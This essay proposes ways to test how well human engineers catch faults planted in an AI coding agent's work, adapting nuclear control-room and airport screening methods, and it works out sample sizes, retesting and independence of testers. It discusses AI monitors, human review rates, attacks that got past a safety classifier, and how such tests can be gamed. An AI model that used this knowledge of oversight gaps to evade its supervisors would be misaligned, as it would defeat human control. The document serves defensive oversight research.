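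Nobody seems to know how well this predicts safe operation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) reports on a workshop where some of the invited experts said they knew of no comparison between validation results and data from plants in service. The guidance doesn't specify how many crews or scenarios are enough. In a Korean example, three crews each spent a week on seven scenarios. Robert Fuld of Westinghouse argued that passing only corroborates a design's adequacy, although failing shows that the design is inadequate.

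As one remedy, *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019), from the same agency, proposes a series of tests that starts with early designs and continues once the plant is running. Its reviewers doubted that pooling raw data from different stages made sense, so the final version recommends combining the conclusions from each stage instead.

### Testing airport screeners

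The airport method, threat image projection, projects a stored image of a threat onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system reveals whether it was a projected one. If so, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the projected image. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 comment by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

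Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained a projected threat. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners who did better on projected threats also did better on real ones, with the odds of finding a smuggled item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in the projected-threat score.

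But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so threat image projection overstates how many real threats they would find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Buser and colleagues also had no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as an oversized bottle. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real bombs they would catch.

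### A protocol for an AI agent

The protocol below is a new proposal that combines the two methods. Suppose 20 engineers will supervise a coding agent that changes a company's billing software.

1. The tester records the versions of the model and harness, the agent's permissions, the display, how many agents each engineer runs and the time budget for each kind of harm.
2. The tester chooses the classes of fault, prepares seeded errors for each, and fixes the pass marks before anyone takes the test.
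3. The 20 engineers do their normal work, with their usual deadlines and interruptions. Anyone who helped to prepare the test stays out of it.
4. Seeded errors appear at unpredictable points, in about one action in 50. The rest of the work is sound, as far as the tester can establish.
5. The tester sometimes pauses the agent, hides the trace and asks what the agent has done and what it will do next.
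6. An engineer who objects to an action has to get the agent back on course and repair any damage.

The classes of fault might include a destructive command shown in the approval prompt, a leak of customer data spread over several harmless-looking steps, and a defect in finished code that the automatic checks miss. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way a flexible agent might fail. The tester should therefore take faults from the agent's own logs and from published incidents, and state which classes the test leaves out.

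Each seed also needs checking, since a tester can easily plant something that isn't a fault. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws in machine-learning experiments, has a good procedure for this. Reviewers see an original experiment and an altered copy side by side and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential. A tester could drop any seed that reviewers judge unfair or inconsequential.

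The pauses in step 5 should be unrelated to the seeds, or engineers will learn that a pause means trouble. As with Endsley's freezes, some sessions should have no pauses, for comparison.

| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Catches | Share of seeded errors in each class that the engineer rejects or corrects |
| False alarms | Share of sound actions the engineer rejects, after a second reviewer has checked the rejected actions for real faults |
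| Delay | Time from the first faulty action to the objection, and from there to the agent's last harmful effect |
| Final harm | Damage remaining at the end, compared with a rerun in which nobody intervenes |

The last row matters because a supervisor can catch a fault too late, and because interruptions have drawbacks too. *ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly scores five AI supervisors on the damage they prevent across 87 agent runs, minus a penalty for interruptions. In 25 of those runs the agent succeeded without help, so any intervention was a false alarm. The same scoring would work for people if the tester runs everything in a copy of the company's systems and can restore that copy to the moment of the fault.

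### How many seeded errors?

Suppose the company wants to show that its engineers catch at least 95% of faults in one class. If their true rate were exactly 95%, their chance of catching 59 in a row would be:

**0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048**

A supervisor with a 95% catch rate has just under a 5% chance of making 59 catches in a row, so 59 catches without a miss show a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. With 58, the chance is 5.1%, which is slightly too high. The same calculation gives the number of catches needed to show other rates, and a longer test can allow for one miss.

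| Catch rate to show, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The test is hard to pass even for good supervisors. A team with a true catch rate of 99% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 faults. A company that expects to pass narrowly should therefore decide, before it sees any results, to run a longer test that allows a few misses.

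The test is long because the seeds are rare. At one seed in 50 actions, 59 seeds require 2,950 actions. The median decision in Hossain's experiment took about 33 seconds with the most informative display. At that pace, the whole test would take 27 hours, or about 80 minutes per engineer. That covers only one class of fault and excludes the time for corrections and questions. Making half the actions faulty would cut the test to about an hour in total, but engineers would soon be looking for a fault in every action.

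### Why 59 tests of one person are not enough

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Repeated trials on the same person break this assumption. If half the engineers read every prompt and catch every fault, while the other half approve everything unread, the team catches 50% of faults. But a tester who runs all 59 trials on one randomly chosen engineer has an even chance of seeing a perfect score.

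Even if the company cares only about that one engineer, the trials affect each other. An engineer who finds a seed early will probably search harder for the next one, and a tired one may miss several in a row.

Treating several tasks by the same person as independent can change a study's conclusion. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught more silent defects just after a visible failure than when a correct solution came in between. The probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 2.3% when they treated every task as independent. It doubled to 4.6% when they accounted for some people having done two tasks.

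Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by the design effect:

**Design effect = 1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation**

The correlation measures how alike one person's results are, compared with results from different people. If it is 0.2 and each of the 20 engineers faces three seeds, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. The 60 trials then give as much information as about 43 independent trials. To get as much information as 60 independent trials would give, each engineer has to face six seeds, for 120 trials in all.

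With ten engineers, no number of seeds would be enough. However many seeds each engineer faces, the results can't give more information than 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 independent trials would, because the tester has still seen only ten people. This limit applies if the company also wants to know about future supervisors. If those ten are the only people who will ever do the job, more trials on each do help.

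The Korean control-room test shows how little a test with few crews can establish. If all 21 runs had succeeded and been independent, they would have shown a success rate of at least 87% with 95% confidence. If each crew counts as one trial, three successes out of three show only that at least 37% of such crews would succeed, with the same confidence.

Judging individuals takes many more trials than judging a team. At the European airport, a screener needed an average of about 125 projected threats before the score was reliable enough for a first impression, and about 480 for the level that Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score affects someone's job. The number of trials needed rose over the four years because most screeners came to score near the top, so their scores were hard to tell apart. An engineer should therefore not be fired for missing one of only six seeds.

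None of these numbers carry over from one class of fault to another. If the engineers catch 59 destructive commands out of 59, the company still doesn't know whether they would notice a leak assembled from harmless steps. Catch rates can differ widely even within a class, as they did among the silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment. So each class needs its own 59 trials with a variety of faults, because 59 versions of the same deletion would mostly test whether people recognise that deletion.

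### When to test again

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) leave open whether a company should repeat such tests after every system update or change of staff. They also warn that these studies take a lot of money and expertise. As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result without showing whether supervisors catch errors.

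The NRC's rule for modified control rooms is a better starting point for deciding when to test again. Unless a change is minor, a company has to consider a new test when the change alters people's tasks, makes those tasks more demanding, or affects displays and procedures in a way that could make people perform worse. For an AI agent, a new model should normally count as a major change even if the screen looks identical, because it may make different mistakes and describe them more persuasively. The same applies to new permissions, a new display or more agents per supervisor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds a less obvious change, where an automatic monitor starts sending different cases to its human reviewers through the same interface.

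Repeating the full test for each model would be impractical for a company that gets a new one every few months, but a short check can detect a large drop in the engineers' catch rate. If the rate has fallen from 95% to 70%, a check with 14 seeds will produce two or more misses about 95% of the time. If the rate is still 95%, it will do so only 15% of the time. The company could run the full test whenever the short check produces at least two misses. However, the short check would often fail to detect a fall from 95% to 90%.

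Supervisors' skills can also change, even when the software doesn't. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how other professions deal with this. US reactor operators take an operating test every year and have to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A company could similarly test new supervisors before they start and all supervisors once a year, with a few live seeds in between.

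Live seeds also affect the catch rate they are used to measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and airports use projected threats partly to counteract this. If engineers pass a test with one seed in 50 actions and then see no seeds for a year, their catch rate will probably fall. The company should either keep seeding at a similar rate or treat the test result as an overestimate.

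Testers can supplement seeded errors with real ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reviewing a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses and checking flagged cases to estimate false alarms. This is slow if real faults are rare, but it can reveal kinds of fault that the testers didn't think to plant.

### Where to set the pass mark

An absolute pass mark should depend on how often the agent goes wrong and how much damage the company can accept. If an agent attempts 200 dangerous actions a year and the company can tolerate ten getting through, supervisors must catch 95% of them, or 99.5% if it can tolerate only one. This method has the advantage of basing the pass mark on harm, but the company rarely knows in advance how many dangerous actions the agent will attempt.

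The alternative is to compare people with an automated check, as Anthropic did. Its classifier scored 89% and its testers 13.6%, but neither would meet a 95% pass mark. A comparison can therefore show which safeguard is better without showing that either is good enough. Separate scores also don't show how much each safeguard adds to the other. The most useful figure for deciding whether to pay for human review is the share of the classifier's misses that people catch, which was 6 out of 116 in Anthropic's study.

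It seems best to apply the absolute mark to the people and software together, and to use the comparison to decide where to spend money on improving them.

### Testing the person or the whole system

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that people review about 50. Even if those reviewers caught every fault they saw, what they caught would depend almost entirely on how the software chose the 50. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety company Apollo Research, therefore want developers to measure how often planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, and to report the results to the government.

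If only the whole system is tested, good software can hide that people have lost the ability to work without it. In a hypothetical example from Gan and Gan's mathematical model, an organisation with a very good automatic checker catches 99.3% of errors, so it stops paying for practice and catches only 21.5% when the checker fails. With a worse checker, it catches 86.8% normally and 75% when the checker fails. There is also some real evidence of this kind. After hospitals introduced AI that finds growths during colonoscopy, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though other changes at the hospitals could explain some of that fall.

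If the company expects people to take over when the automatic checks fail, it should run part of the test with those checks switched off. Otherwise, it can skip this part to save money, but it should stop describing its staff as a backup.

### Who should run the test?

The developer knows the agent best, but the supervisors usually work for the developer's customers. Tests of the developer's own staff can't establish how well another company's engineers will supervise the agent. The developer could instead supply seeds and the software to insert them, and let each customer run the test. Langer and colleagues note that such studies require people trained in psychology or human–computer interaction, so small firms would still need help.

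Both also have a reason to want a good score. The NRC accepts testers from the same company if they had no part in the design, which is cheap, but they still have the same employer as the designers. An outside tester is more independent and can keep some of the test secret. When Anthropic strengthened its auto mode classifier, Apollo Research first shared a set of successful attacks and later retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier then caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. Anthropic couldn't have got that result by tuning the classifier to the test, but it still chose the tester. For agents that could do serious public harm, there is a good case for having a regulator choose the tester.

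### Do people behave differently in a test?

Supervisors will almost certainly behave differently if they know they are being tested. The NRC warns that people may try to excel because someone is watching, or may give the result they think the testers want. It adds that a test can lack the ordinary conflict between safety and getting the work done. Engineers in a test have no customer waiting, so they have time to read everything.

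Keeping normal deadlines and using long sessions should reduce this effect. The company can also tell engineers that it sometimes plants errors without telling them when, which is fairer than complete secrecy and hides almost as much. It can run a few covert tests alongside the announced ones, as airports do. If engineers catch 90% of planted errors in announced sessions but 60% in covert ones, 60% is the better estimate of how many they catch in everyday work.

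### Do people learn to spot the seeds?

Airport screeners may have learned to recognize the images used to test them. Their catch rate for projected threats rose over four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year, so many stayed in use for a long time.

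Coding agents have characteristic habits, so a seed written by a person could stand out by its style alone. Testers can avoid this by using mistakes that the same agent has actually made, or by having the agent write the faulty version. They should also compare catch rates for new and old seeds, because a large gap suggests that people recognise the old ones. *ReplayRCA* includes a check for whether supervisors relied on style. Most of its successful runs came from one model and all of its failures came from others, so a supervisor could have scored well by recognising each model's style. Supervisors who did this would have raised fewer false alarms on that one model's successful runs, but they raised them on 18% of those runs and only 8% of the other models' successful runs.

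### Is it safe to plant errors in live work?

A projected bomb is only an image on the screen, so missing it does no harm. Approval prompts can be tested just as safely because the tester can change only the text, as in Anthropic's study. Planting a defect in billing code is riskier because customers will get the wrong bill if the engineer misses the defect and the tester forgets to remove it.

Testers should plant such defects only in a copy of the code, or have software block any release until it has removed every seed on a list that the agent can't edit. A seed can also distract from a real fault in the same action, so an engineer who catches one should have to review the original action before approving it, just as screeners have to inspect the bag again. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that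 it contains no projection. Engineers should therefore treat anything they object to that turns out not to be a seed as a possible real fault.

### What happens when companies publish their scores?

Companies will have an incentive to make the test easier. They can choose obvious faults or train their staff on the seeded ones. At the 2015 workshop, when some experts suggested standard accident scenarios for all reactors, others worried that the test would be meaningless if operators knew what was in them. Keeping the seeded faults secret and regularly replacing them would help.

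Supervisors can also raise their catch rate by rejecting more of everything. In Gan and Gan's illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the catch rate during a breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no gain in skill. A published catch rate should therefore come with the false-alarm rate and the results for each class of fault.

Repeating the test until the team passes is harder to detect. A team with a true catch rate of 95% has only a 5% chance of catching all 59 faults in one test, but a 39% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. Outside testers can prevent this by registering every attempt before it begins and publishing all the results.
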